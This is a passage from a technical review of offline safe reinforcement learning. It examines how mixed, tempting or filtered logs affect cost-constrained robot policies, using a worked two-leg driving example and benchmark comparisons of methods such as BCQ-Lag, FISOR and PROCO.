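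The effect of staying close to logged behaviour depends on what the log contains. For a running robot whose recordings all lasted 1,000 steps, policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the behaviour policy. Training on logs that combined several behaviour policies also required better rewards, because a policy could stay within the data in many ways.

Li and colleagues state that if the log covers only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within it, then a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm will, with high probability, visit only safe states. They tested this on offline Safety-Gymnasium tasks by deleting every transition with a cost and running two ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. Costs were generally low, except on the circle tasks, and overall performance was comparable to the best specialised method for each task. They describe these results as preliminary.

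A mixed dataset does not meet the condition as it stands, because it also covers unsafe states. On the nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks that Keswani and colleagues report, a policy cloned from the whole log has an average cost of 7.7 times the limit. A policy can therefore follow such a log closely and still far exceed the limit.

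## When the logged behaviour is itself unsafe

Keeping a policy close to its log makes sense only if the logged behaviour is worth following, and in a mixed dataset only some of it is. Xu and colleagues argued in 2021 that the usual formulation, which requires both low cost and closeness to the log, may have no solution on such data. A policy that meets the closeness constraint takes each action about as often as it appears in the log. If many of those actions are unsafe, the policy repeats them and may exceed the cost limit.

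### Two constraints with no common solution

The junction in the two-leg example, where half the logged drivers took the shortcut at a cost of 1, is small enough to check this argument exactly. Suppose the limit on average cost is 0.1, so that the robot may take the shortcut on at most one trip in ten. Of all the policies that meet this limit, the one nearest to the log takes the shortcut exactly 10% of the time. Its KL divergence from the log is

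$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37 .$$

If a policy must stay within a KL divergence of, say, 0.2 from the logged policy at the junction, it cannot meet the cost limit. The robot can reduce its use of the shortcut only to about 19.5% of trips, which is still nearly twice the limit.

A mixed log produces this conflict only when the limit is so far below the log's own cost that meeting it requires more divergence than the closeness bound allows. In this log, a limit of 0.5 requires no divergence, because a perfect copy of the log already meets it. A limit of 0 requires a divergence of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so a developer who allows 0.7 avoids the conflict at any limit.

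Averaging the bound over states also loosens it. *OSIL* (2026), a method for learning safe policies by imitation, starts from a KL bound that holds in every state but replaces it with a bound on the average because the original is intractable. On the two-leg route, the robot can copy the log exactly on leg one and depart from it only at the junction, so the average KL over the two decisions need only be 0.18. If one decision in a hundred were dangerous, the required average would be 0.004. But, as Cohen and colleagues warned, a small average can still allow a large departure at a single decision.

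In long tasks, the theory says little about whether a conflict exists. The performance difference lemma gives a minimum distance that a policy must move to bring its cost down to the limit:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\beta}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\pi_\beta)\big] \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\gamma)^2}{C_{\max}}\,\big(C(\pi_\beta) - \kappa\big).$$

On the nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks where a cloned policy incurs 7.7 times the permitted cost, the right-hand side is about 0.0007, assuming $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost of at most 1 per step and a training limit of 1. This means that at least one action in about 1,500 must change. This is only a lower bound, and the true requirement may be much higher. One well-chosen change, such as braking before a bend, can prevent many steps of cost.

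The usual method gives each constraint its own Lagrange multiplier. If no policy satisfies both constraints, the multipliers can keep rising during training. At the junction, the shortcut's reward advantage of 4 affects the policy only through the ratio $4/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on closeness, so reward matters less as $\alpha$ grows. If the same $\alpha$ applies in every state, the robot also loses its incentive to drive fast on leg one, where driving fast does not count against the safety constraint.

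Xu and colleagues built logs for three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, in which the cost was the torque applied by the motors and the limit was 30. Half of each log's two million transitions came from a policy trained to respect the limit, and half from a policy trained only for reward. They added a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier to two ordinary offline methods, BCQ and BEAR. The resulting methods, BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, have become common baselines.

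In BEAR-Lag, the multipliers for cost and closeness rose alternately, which reduced the influence of reward. BCQ-Lag did better, but its scores fluctuated during training. Both earned less reward than CPQ, Xu and colleagues' own method, which has no explicit closeness constraint. These results are consistent with the argument but don't prove it, because all the logs had the same half-and-half mixture, and two multipliers can also oscillate when a solution exists but the step sizes are poorly chosen.

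### The price of closeness in reward

With a KL penalty of fixed weight $\alpha$ and accurate critics, a large enough cost multiplier $\lambda$ always brings use of the shortcut below 10%, but the policy earns less reward.

Applying the exponential-weight solution from the previous section to the whole two-leg route gives $\lambda = 4 + \alpha\ln 9$, which holds the shortcut at exactly 10% at the junction. The expected reward on leg two is therefore $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.4$ for every $\alpha$. On leg one, both speeds have zero safety cost and lead to the same junction, so the choice between them depends only on their rewards and how often each appears in the log. The robot drives fast with probability $1/(1+e^{-3/\alpha})$.

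| Weight on closeness, α | Multiplier λ | Fast on leg one | Average return | KL divergence, both legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.0 | 100% | 5.40 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 95% | 5.26 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 73% | 4.59 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 26.0 | 57% | 4.12 | 0.38 |

As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the return falls to 3.90 and the divergence falls to 0.37, the minimum that the cost limit allows. Every policy in the table has the same average cost of 0.1, so stronger penalties do not make the policy safer here. All of the lost return comes from leg one, where the robot drives slowly because half the logged drivers did.

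The penalty's benefit is that it limits the damage from critic errors. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 3 nearly kept the robot off the misjudged off-road route, but with accurate critics the same change only lowers the return. A developer has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing how large the critics' errors are. A single weight also applies the same caution to harmless decisions as to dangerous ones.

Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general ceiling on reward under a density constraint. If the KL divergence in either direction is at most $2\epsilon$, or the total variation distance at most $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, then

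$$R(\pi) \;\le\; R(\pi_\beta) + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step. They conclude that a policy can remain far from optimal even when the log contains the best behaviour, if the log as a whole is poor. The conclusion is right, as the slow driving on leg one illustrates, but the ceiling itself is usually too high to matter. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it lies above the highest possible return unless the permitted KL divergence is below 0.00005.

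### Why the right strength depends on the mixture

Suppose a developer settles on $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 6.2$, which meet the limit on the original log. The next log comes from a less careful fleet, in which 90% of the trips are fast-then-shortcut. The roads, rewards and costs are the same, and the critics are still accurate. In the formula, the odds of taking the shortcut are

$$\frac{\pi(\text{shortcut})}{\pi(\text{careful})} = \frac{\pi_\beta(\text{shortcut})}{\pi_\beta(\text{careful})}\; e^{(4-\lambda)/\alpha} = 9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 1 .$$

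The robot now takes the shortcut half the time, which is five times the limit. Its average return rises to 6.98, so a developer who looked only at reward would think the new policy is better.

| Shortcuts in the log | Smallest KL that meets the limit | Shortcuts at α = 1, λ = 6.2 | λ needed at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1% | 4.0 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 5% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 10% | 6.2 |
| 90% | 1.76 | 50% | 8.4 |
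| 99% | 3.82 | 92% | 10.8 |

The same settings are too cautious for a mostly safe log and far too lax for a mostly unsafe one. A multiplier that adjusts during training would reach the values in the last column if the cost critic is accurate. A fixed closeness bound cannot adapt. At the junction, a bound of 1 leaves ample room to meet the cost limit when half the trips are unsafe, but when 90% are unsafe, the policy cannot satisfy both the bound and the limit.

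The same choice arises in *OSIL*. It imitates the whole mixed log because the log contains high-return trajectories. It also uses a cost critic to steer the policy away from risky actions. *OSIL* describes its weight $\alpha$ as a balance between safety and performance. In the two-leg example, a policy trained only to imitate the log and avoid cost would need a cost weight 2.2 times the imitation weight for the half-unsafe log and 4.4 times for the 90% unsafe log.

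A support constraint removes this dependence because it ignores how often each permitted action occurs in the log. Both choices at the junction are in the log, so the robot may take the shortcut 10% of the time, or never, however often the drivers took it. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the simplest form of this constraint, with a fixed penalty outside the support and none inside it.

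Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, connect the two kinds of constraint in one formula. Their method maximises reward and the randomness of the policy while requiring the chosen actions to be likely enough under the behaviour policy. With the cost term from the previous section added, the solution is

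$$\pi(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_\beta(a\mid s)^{k}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a)-\lambda Q_c(s,a)}{\alpha}\right).$$

At $k = 1$ this is the KL solution. At $k = 0$ it depends on which actions appear in the log but not on how often they appear. As $k$ grows, it approaches imitation of the most common actions. On the 90% unsafe log, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 6.2$, the robot takes the shortcut on 10% of trips at $k = 0$, 25% at $k = 0.5$, 50% at $k = 1$ and 90% at $k = 2$.

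Han and colleagues raise $k$ during training when the average of $\log\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$ over the policy's actions is below a threshold, and lower it when the average is above. Their problem has no cost limit. If one is added, it can again conflict with keeping the policy close to the log. On the 90% unsafe log, careful driving has a log-probability of about −2.3 and the shortcut about −0.1, so meeting a threshold of −1 would require the robot to take the shortcut on at least 59% of trips.

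Support constraints can also exclude safe behaviour when it is rare. If only one logged trip in a hundred was careful and the support threshold is 5%, careful driving falls outside the support and the robot has to take the shortcut. Lowering the threshold admits rare safe actions, but also rare recording errors and actions that appear in the model of the log but not in the log itself. Mao and colleagues call the support constraint the least restrictive option but note that it needs an accurate model of the behaviour policy, which is hard to learn when actions have many dimensions and form several clusters.

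One proposed substitute needs no such model. It lets the critic's lookahead use any action within a small distance of a logged one. The distance is larger around logged actions with poor estimated reward and smaller around those with good estimated reward, so at the junction the search would be wider around careful driving than around the shortcut. However, the rule ignores cost, and an action close to a safe one can be unsafe, as when a car passes close to a wall.

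Sampling can also turn a support constraint back into a density constraint. A method that draws ten proposals from a perfect model of the 90% unsafe log has a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of drawing no careful option. It then has to choose among ten shortcuts, even if the cost critic assigns them all a high cost. Drawing a hundred proposals makes this chance negligible, but it would be 37% if only 1% of the logged trips were careful.

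### Tempting and conservative datasets

Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, give names to the two ways in which a log can mislead a policy that stays close to it. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest reward among those that meet the cost limit. A policy $\pi$ is tempting if it earns more than this optimum, and conservative if both its reward and its cost are lower:

$$\text{tempting: } R(\pi) > R(\pi^*), \qquad \text{conservative: } R(\pi) < R(\pi^*) \text{ and } C(\pi) < C(\pi^*).$$

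A dataset is called tempting or conservative after the policy that produced it. Every tempting policy exceeds the cost limit, since otherwise it would be the optimum. Staying close to a tempting dataset therefore leads to violations, while staying close to a conservative one gives up reward. Yao and colleagues call the gap between the log and the optimum the safe dataset mismatch.

In the two-leg example with a cost limit of 0.1, the optimal policy has a reward of 5.4 and a cost of 0.1. The slow-then-careful trips are a conservative dataset, with reward 2 and cost 0. The fast-then-shortcut trips are a tempting dataset, with reward 9 and cost 1. Pooled in equal shares, they have an average reward of 5.5 and an average cost of 0.5, so the mixture is barely tempting, with a reward only 0.1 above the optimum. The labels "conservative" and "tempting" depend on the cost limit, as "safe" and "unsafe"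 do.

Some logs are neither tempting nor conservative. For example, a driver who is slow and collides often has a lower reward and a higher cost than the optimum. If the cost limit is zero, no policy can be conservative, because its cost would have to be negative.

Yao and colleagues also bound how far a learned policy's cost can lie from the optimum's:

$$\big|C(\pi) - C(\pi^*)\big| \;\le\; \frac{2C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big( D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(d^{\mathcal D}, d^*\big) + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^*}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi^*(\cdot\mid s))\big]\Big).$$

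Here $d^{\mathcal D}$ is the distribution of states in the log, and $d^*$ is the distribution of states that the optimal policy visits. The first term measures how much these distributions differ, and the second measures how differently the learned and optimal policies act in those states. Keeping the learned policy close to a poor log keeps the second term large, because a policy that imitates poor behaviour cannot also match the optimal policy.

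The proof first derives the bound using the learned policy's state distribution, then substitutes the log's. This substitution assumes that the learned policy's distribution generally lies between the log's and the optimal policy's. If a robot leaves the road, it reaches states that appear in neither distribution, and the substitution fails.

The inequality is also an upper bound, so violations are possible but not inevitable when the mismatch is large. For a policy that perfectly copies the half-unsafe log, the bound on the cost gap over the two legs is 1.8 (with two steps in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$), while the actual gap is 0.4. More than half of the 1.8 comes from the difference between slow and fast driving, which does not affect cost.

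### Baselines on tempting data

Yao and colleagues tested the effect on six Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, using tempting versions of the logs in which safe demonstrations were sparse. The cost limit was 20, and each result is an average over three training runs. The table gives normalised reward, then normalised cost. FISOR, Zheng and colleagues' method, estimates the feasible states before training a policy.

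| Task | Cloning | BCQ-Lag | BEAR-Lag | CPQ | FISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.55 / 2.04 | 0.51 / 1.96 | 0.65 / 4.38 | 0.25 / 1.34 | 0.17 / 0.04 |
| CarRun | 0.94 / 1.50 | 0.96 / 2.31 | 0.55 / 8.44 | 0.63 / 1.43 | 0.85 / 0.15 |
| DroneRun | 0.62 / 3.48 | 0.76 / 5.19 | 0.10 / 3.72 | 0.13 / 2.29 | 0.44 / 2.52 |
| BallCircle | 0.73 / 2.53 | 0.76 / 2.62 | 0.89 / 2.84 | 0.39 / 0.73 | 0.28 / 0.00 |
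| CarCircle | 0.59 / 3.39 | 0.79 / 3.25 | 0.80 / 2.89 | 0.64 / 0.12 | 0.24 / 0.15 |
| DroneCircle | 0.82 / 3.29 | 0.88 / 3.90 | 0.89 / 4.03 | 0.01 / 3.16 | 0.49 / 0.02 |

BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag exceed the cost limit on all six tasks. Yao and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, which pushes the policy towards the unsafe behaviour in the log. That can only be part of the explanation, because copying the log would give roughly the same cost as behaviour cloning. Both methods have higher average normalised costs (3.2 and 4.4) than cloning (2.7), even though both use a multiplier meant to lower cost.

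At the junction, a policy with accurate critics takes the shortcut more often than the log does only if $\lambda$ is below 4, which is too low to cancel the shortcut's extra reward. On the benchmark, either the multipliers were also too small to cancel the extra reward of unsafe behaviour, or the cost critics underestimated cost. The results also weaken the case for support constraints as a practical remedy, since Mao and colleagues classify both BCQ and BEAR as support methods.

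Results on the full logs support the same conclusion. In the comparison by Keswani and colleagues, with a cost limit of 5, BCQ-Lag averages a reward of 0.71 and a cost of 10.63 over eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, almost the same as cloning's 0.72 and 10.58. These averages match by coincidence and are not evidence that BCQ-Lag copies the log. Its cost is lower than cloning's on five tasks and higher on three, including DroneRun, where it is 17.98 against 5.21. On Walker2dVel, a speed-limited walking task, BCQ-Lag reaches a reward of 0.80 at zero cost, while cloning has 6.19 times the permitted cost. On that task, at least, BCQ-Lag could stay close to an unsafe log and still meet the cost limit.

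FISOR, by contrast, is too cautious on the tempting logs. It meets the limit on every task except DroneRun, five of the six, but its reward is often low. On BallCircle it gets a reward of 0.28 at zero cost, while cloning gets 0.73 at 2.53 times the limit. Yao and colleagues attribute the low reward to the shortage of trajectories that combine low cost with high reward. FISOR is also designed to avoid any violation, so it leaves the permitted cost of 20 unused. On the full BallCircle log, Keswani and colleagues report that FISOR gets a reward of 0.34, also at zero cost. The two papers scale reward differently, but the small change suggests that much of the caution comes from the method rather than the tempting data.

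The most direct evidence that the mixture matters comes from changing the dataset while keeping the algorithm fixed. OASIS, the method Yao and colleagues propose, trains BCQ-Lag on a generated dataset with lower cost. BCQ-Lag then meets the cost limit on all six tasks. On BallCircle, its reward is 0.70 and its cost is 0.45 times the limit, but on DroneRun its reward falls from 0.76 to 0.13.

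## What is lost when unsafe data are removed before training

Yao and colleagues made BCQ-Lag safe by changing only its training data. The simplest such change is safe-only filtering, which deletes every trajectory whose total cost exceeds the limit. It needs only each trajectory's total cost, or a label of safe or unsafe. Any learning method can be used on the remaining data, but behaviour cloning is the usual choice.

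If every remaining trajectory has a cost of at most $\kappa$, their average cost is also at most $\kappa$, so a policy that copies them accurately meets the limit. Cloning also needs no cost critic, which could underestimate danger, and no Lagrange multiplier, which would have to be tuned. In the two-leg example, with any limit below 1, the filter deletes the fast-then-shortcut trips and keeps the slow-then-careful ones. A policy cloned from the filtered log has a return of 2 and a cost of 0, while one cloned from the whole log has a return of 5.5 and a cost of 0.5.

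### Cloning the whole log or only its safe part

Liu and colleagues used behaviour cloning on both versions of the DSRL logs and give results for 23 representative tasks. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) lists results for all 38 tasks. The two sets of results match almost exactly on the tasks they share, so they probably come from the same runs. Each cell in the table gives normalised reward, then normalised cost.

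| Simulator | Tasks | Clone of the whole log | Clone of safe trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 15 representative | 0.34 / 2.30 | 0.27 / 0.60 |
| Safety-Gymnasium | all 21 | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.34 / 0.75 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 5 representative | 0.57 / 3.35 | 0.48 / 0.84 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | all 8 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.52 / 0.82 |
| MetaDrive | 3 representative | 0.49 / 2.09 | 0.20 / 1.20 |
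| MetaDrive | all 9 | 0.42 / 2.06 | 0.18 / 0.58 |

Averaged over the three representative MetaDrive tasks, the policy cloned from filtered data exceeds the cost limit. The excess comes from one task, a difficult road with sparse traffic, where this policy incurs 3.25 times the permitted cost, compared with 1.80 times for a policy cloned from the whole log. On the other eight MetaDrive tasks, the policy cloned from filtered data stays well within the limit.

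Filtering works well for meeting an average cost limit. The clone of the whole log meets the limit on 7 of the 38 tasks, and the filtered clone meets it on 31. Three of the filtered clone's seven failures exceed the limit by 10% or less. The filtered clone is safe on 19 of the 23 representative tasks. The next best method, a sequence model that takes a target reward and cost as inputs, is safe on 13, and BCQ-Lag is safe on 7.

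Filtering lowered the clone's reward on all seven tasks where the clone of the whole log was already safe, for example from 0.65 to 0.43 on PointGoal1. The loss depends on whether the unsafe trajectories earned more reward than the safe ones. On Walker2dVelocity, filtering cut the cost from 3.88 to 0.04 and left the reward at 0.79, so the safe trajectories there must have earned about as much as the unsafe ones.

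Filtering also leaves less data. Liu and colleagues found that most algorithms had higher constraint costs when trained on a smaller share of the trajectories. With fewer examples, a cloned policy makes more mistakes, and one mistake can take it to states that the filtered log does not cover.

Wrong labels cause more trouble when most of the log is unsafe. Gong and colleagues count about 20% of their sampled trajectory segments on BallRun as safe under a limit of 10. If one label in ten is wrong, then out of every 100 segments the filter keeps 18 of the 20 safe ones and 8 of the 80 unsafe ones, so about 30% of the data it keeps is unsafe. When Gong and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels at random, the cost of a policy cloned from safe segments rose from 1.13 to 3.98 on BallRun and from 0.68 to 1.57 on BallCircle, but the cost fell on two drone tasks.

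### Good steps inside unsafe trajectories

A trajectory with 15 violations in 1,000 steps is unsafe under a limit of 10, so the filter deletes its 985 harmless steps along with the 15 violations. In the two-leg example, the deleted trips contain the only evidence that the robot can drive the first leg fast without a violation.

Stitching means combining good parts of different trajectories into behaviour that no single trajectory shows. Bellman updates can do this when trajectories pass through the same state. With a multiplier above 4, the best choice at the junction is the careful road, which only the slow drivers took. The estimate is then $4 + 1 = 5$ for driving fast on leg one and $1 + 1 = 2$ for driving slowly. The robot therefore drives fast on leg one and then takes the careful road, with a return of 5 and a cost of 0.

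After filtering, driving fast is an out-of-distribution action, so no algorithm can reliably learn from the filtered log that driving fast is safe, even if it stitches trajectories well. With continuous states, stitching is harder even on the full log, because trajectories rarely pass through exactly the same state and the critic has to generalise between similar ones.

The gap between the two approaches also depends on the cost limit. The table compares a policy cloned from the filtered log with the best policy that uses only actions that appear in the whole log. Each cell lists return, then cost.

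| Cost limit | Clone of the filtered log | Best policy using logged actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 / 0 | 5.4 / 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 / 0 | 7 / 0.5 |
| 1 | 5.5 / 0.5 | 9 / 1 |

When the limit is between 0 and 1, the filtered clone cannot use the extra allowance. The limit applies to the average over trips, but the filter applies it to each trip separately. The filter therefore deletes every trip with a shortcut, even when the limit would permit one on every second trip.

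If the developer later raises the limit, the filtered log will lack the additional data that the new limit allows. In Gong and colleagues' samples, the safe share of segments rises from 20% at a limit of 10 to 40% at a limit of 40 on BallRun, and from 17% to 40% on BallCircle. A developer who had stored only the data filtered at 10 would have lost about half of the data that a limit of 40 allows. Lowering the limit is easier because the developer can filter the remaining data again.

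### Removing comparisons with unsafe behaviour

Gong and colleagues tested a related kind of filtering on PreSa, their method for learning without numerical rewards or costs. PreSa trains on pairs of short trajectory segments. Each pair has a label for which segment did better at the task, and each segment has a separate label of safe or unsafe. PreSa learns to make the preferred segments more likely, while a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier favours safe segments over unsafe ones.

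In one experiment, removing every pair of segments in which the preferred one was unsafe, including all pairs with two unsafe segments, lowered average reward from 0.41 to 0.05 and raised average cost from 0.81 to 1.77 on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. This suggests that reward information matters even when it comes from unsafe trajectories.

Removing the unsafe data lowered reward on all eight tasks. Cost rose on three tasks, most of all on BallRun (from 0.09 to 5.46), and fell on four others. Some of the policies that were safe after filtering were also useless. On AntCircle, for example, both reward and cost were 0.

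Having fewer pairs probably does not explain the loss of reward. In a separate test, reducing PreSa's pairs from 10,000 to 100 chosen at random left its average reward almost unchanged (0.41 and 0.42), although its cost rose to 2.01. The choice of pairs seems to matter more. In the two-leg example, the fast trip is preferred to the slow one because it earned 9 against 2. The filter removes this comparison because the fast trip is unsafe, and keeps only comparisons between identical slow trips. Comparing single legs would preserve more, since driving fast and driving slowly on leg one are both safe.

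### Safe by luck

So far the shortcut has always had a cost of 1. Suppose instead that it fails at random, with a cost of 1 on 20 of 100 logged trips and 0 on the other 80, so its true average cost is 0.2. A filter with a limit below 1 deletes the 20 failures, and the shortcut's average cost in the remaining data is 0.

The filter selects trips by their outcome, and part of that outcome was luck. If an action makes up a share $q$ of the log and fails with probability $p$, and nothing else causes violations, its share after filtering is

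$$q' = \frac{q(1-p)}{1-qp}.$$

With 100 careful trips and 100 shortcuts, $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0.2$, so shortcuts still make up 44% of the filtered log. A policy cloned from the filtered log has an average cost of 0.089, compared with 0.1 for one cloned from the whole log. A policy trained to maximise reward on the filtered log has an average cost of 0.2, because it always takes the shortcut, which appears harmless in that log.

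Filtering out unsafe trips completely removes an action that always causes a violation, but an action that fails once in a hundred trips keeps nearly its whole share of the log. The filter therefore works worst on rare accidents, which may be the ones that matter most. It can also inflate rewards. If a shortcut earned 5 when it succeeded and 0 when it failed, and it failed one time in five, its true average reward would be 4, but its average in the filtered log would be 5.

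A cost critic trained on the whole log can average over successes and failures. With 100 logged shortcuts, its estimate would typically be within about 0.04 of the true value of 0.2, ignoring neural network error. More data would improve that estimate, but a critic trained only on filtered trips would still estimate 0 even with a million of them.

### Deleting whole trajectories or single transitions

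A less drastic filter deletes only the transitions with a cost. In the original two-leg example, it removes the shortcut and keeps the fast driving that came before it. A policy cloned from the remaining data drives fast half the time, always takes the careful road, and has a return of 3.5 with zero cost. With a reward critic, the policy can always drive fast and reach the stitched return of 5.

This works because a robot that arrives fast can still choose the careful road. If it could not slow down in time, it would always end up on the shortcut. The filtered log would still include driving fast as a step with a reward of 4 and no cost, but not the violation that always follows. A policy trained on this log might well drive fast every time. Deleting the whole trajectory would also remove the misleading step.

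*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) focuses on such safe-but-infeasible states, which meet the constraint now but inevitably lead to a violation within a few steps. Logs can contain them even when no data have been removed. For instance, an operator may stop a robot just before it hits an obstacle. The last recorded state has no cost, but the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle if the operator had not stepped in.

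If a run finishes without a violation, then a violation was avoidable from every state it visited, unless the run avoided one only by luck. Keeping only such runs therefore screens out infeasible states. With a positive cost limit, this filter is less effective, because a "safe" run may contain some violations.

Results from Gong and colleagues suggest that it matters whether data are filtered by segment or by trajectory. One of their baselines clones safe segments instead of safe trajectories, with the cost limit scaled down to the segment's length. It meets the limit on 21 of the 38 DSRL tasks, compared with 31 for cloning safe trajectories. In Bullet-Safety-Gym its average cost is 2.11, compared with 0.82. A safe segment may come from a trajectory that violated the constraint a moment later. However, the segment baseline also trains on a sample of the data. On MetaDrive it has the lower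 cost, 0.17 compared with 0.58.

Xue and colleagues removed the unsafe data from 17 Safety-Gymnasium logs, apparently transition by transition, since infeasible states remained. Behavior cloning on the filtered logs gave an average reward of 0.36 and an average cost of 4.44 times the limit of 10, and it was not safe on any task. On the nine tasks that Zheng and colleagues also tested, its cost averaged 4.42 times the limit, compared with 6.05 times when Zheng and colleagues cloned the full logs. The comparison is rough because the runs were separate, but the cost remained far above the limit even after the unsafe data were removed.

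### A cost critic trained without violations

Removing unsafe data harms cost critics, which normally steer a policy away from danger, more than it harms behaviour cloning. If every remaining cost in the log is 0, a critic that outputs 0 everywhere satisfies its Bellman equation exactly. The cost penalty then disappears, and only closeness to the filtered log keeps the policy safe.

Deleting the shortcut from the two-leg log also removes the evidence that it is dangerous. The critics then have no data on its reward or cost, so they extrapolate both. Suppose the model of the filtered log gives the shortcut a probability of 0.001, the cost estimate is 0, and $\alpha = 1$. The robot then takes the shortcut on about 5% of trips if the reward estimate happens to be the correct 5, and on 52% if it is 8.

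Removing only the trajectories whose total cost exceeds a positive limit leaves some violations in the data, but a critic trained on the remaining trajectories can still underestimate cost. If the limit is 10, a critic fitted to their total costs would never estimate more than 10 for any logged action, so every logged action would appear to be within the limit. Bellman updates can produce higher estimates by combining costly parts of several trajectories, but the data still lack examples of the worst accidents.

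Removing unsafe data can have a large effect on FISOR's results. The table compares Zheng and colleagues' results on the whole logs with Xue and colleagues' results on logs without unsafe data, both with a cost limit of 10. Each cell gives normalised reward, then normalised cost.

| Task | FISOR, whole log | FISOR, unsafe data removed |
|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | −0.02 / 0.26 | 0.47 / 28.01 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.06 / 0.33 | 0.80 / 14.56 |
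| HalfCheetahVelocity | 0.89 / 0.00 | 1.03 / 16.13 |
| Average of nine shared tasks | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.60 / 12.63 |

Without examples of violations, FISOR cannot distinguish feasible from infeasible states and only maximizes reward. Its average cost over all 17 tasks is 10.70, compared with 8.66 for BCQ-Lag and 17.58 for CPQ, which both use ordinary cost critics. All three do worse than plain cloning, which has an average cost of 4.44. Cloning has no reward critic to pull its policy away from the safe data, which supports the usual practice of combining filtering with cloning.

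These results seem to conflict with the generally low costs that Li and colleagues found after deleting every transition with a nonzero cost. Pessimism probably explains part of the difference, because it lowers the value of states where the recordings end and so steers the policy away from the gaps left by deleted transitions. FISOR learns its reward values with implicit Q-learning, which does not deliberately lower the value of those states.

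Xue and colleagues also restored a tenth of the unsafe data. FISOR's average cost fell to about 7 and varied little across three random selections. A small sample of violations therefore helps, but it was far from enough in these tests.

### Learning how to recover

Unsafe trajectories also show what drivers did after something had gone wrong. A car sliding towards a wall may be unable to avoid it, but braking can still reduce the number of time steps the car spends in contact with the wall. A log of only careful driving contains few such situations, so it provides few examples of how a policy should respond when a disturbance or its own mistake causes one.

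FISOR trains its policy by weighted behaviour cloning, and in infeasible states it gives more weight to logged actions that lead to smaller future violations. To test the value of this data, Zheng and colleagues set all weights in these states to zero. The critics still trained on the unsafe data, so the change removed only the policy's examples of how to act in infeasible states.

| Task | Normalised cost, full FISOR | Normalised cost, no weight on infeasible states |
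|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.26 | 4.61 |
| CarButton2 | 0.58 | 6.53 |
| CarPush1 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| CarPush2 | 0.89 | 3.10 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.83 | 4.00 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.33 | 5.46 |

Cost rose on every task and exceeded the limit on five of the six. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the missing recovery behaviour. FISOR normally draws 16 proposed actions and picks the one with the lowest estimated hazard, but this helps little if the policy never proposes a good recovery action.

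The experiment isolates one effect of filtering and does not reproduce filtering as a whole. Deleting transitions with a cost would leave some infeasible states in the data, along with the actions that led from them to violations. It would also remove the violations from the critics' training data, whereas this experiment kept them there.

### Logs that never contained violations

Sometimes nobody could have collected unsafe data responsibly, so there is nothing to filter. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* requires safe data. It aims to avoid unsafe states even during training and starts from a behaviour policy that should stay within a safe set. A developer can obtain this policy by imitating a hand-designed controller or by cloning a set of transitions that never visit unsafe states. The policy need not be close to optimal, but it must be varied enough to leave room for improvement.

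A policy cloned from safe data may still act unsafely, so the paper uses it only as a constraint during offline training. The paper reports safer behaviour than existing baselines, with comparable or better performance. This is a good reason not to cause violations just to record them, but it is no reason to delete violations already in a log. Later methods can keep such data and give it less weight.

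Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), by contrast, want logs to include deliberately unsafe behaviour. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, they study robots that learn a safe set offline and then explore within it. They want some demonstrations that reach the goal and others that violate the constraints on purpose, to teach the boundary of the safe set. A controller can deliberately drive into a wall in simulation, but this is rarely acceptable with a real vehicle. The number of demonstrations also mattered. On a simple task of steering around a block, the robot earned no reward with fewer than 125 demonstrations. The safe set shrank during later online training until the robot hardly left its starting position.

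Xue and colleagues' method, PROCO, generates the missing violations artificially. It first trains several networks on the safe log to predict the next state. A large language model then turns a plain-language description of the rule into a short program that labels states as safe or unsafe. The prompt specifies a stricter boundary than the real one. Next, PROCO simulates a single step from many logged states, adding some random variation to the action, and keeps the steps that end in states labelled unsafe. Finally, it trains the hazard critic on these steps and the log.

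The stricter boundary helps because prediction errors grow with every simulated step. A wider unsafe region lies closer to infeasible states, so one step is often enough to reach it. The language model's program must also label as unsafe all of 100 retained unsafe samples and between 10% and 30% of the safe log. On one pushing task, where the real rule forbids coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard, the first draft of the program labelled only 2% of the safe samples as unsafe, and the second labelled 40%. The final draft set the distance at 0.45 metres.

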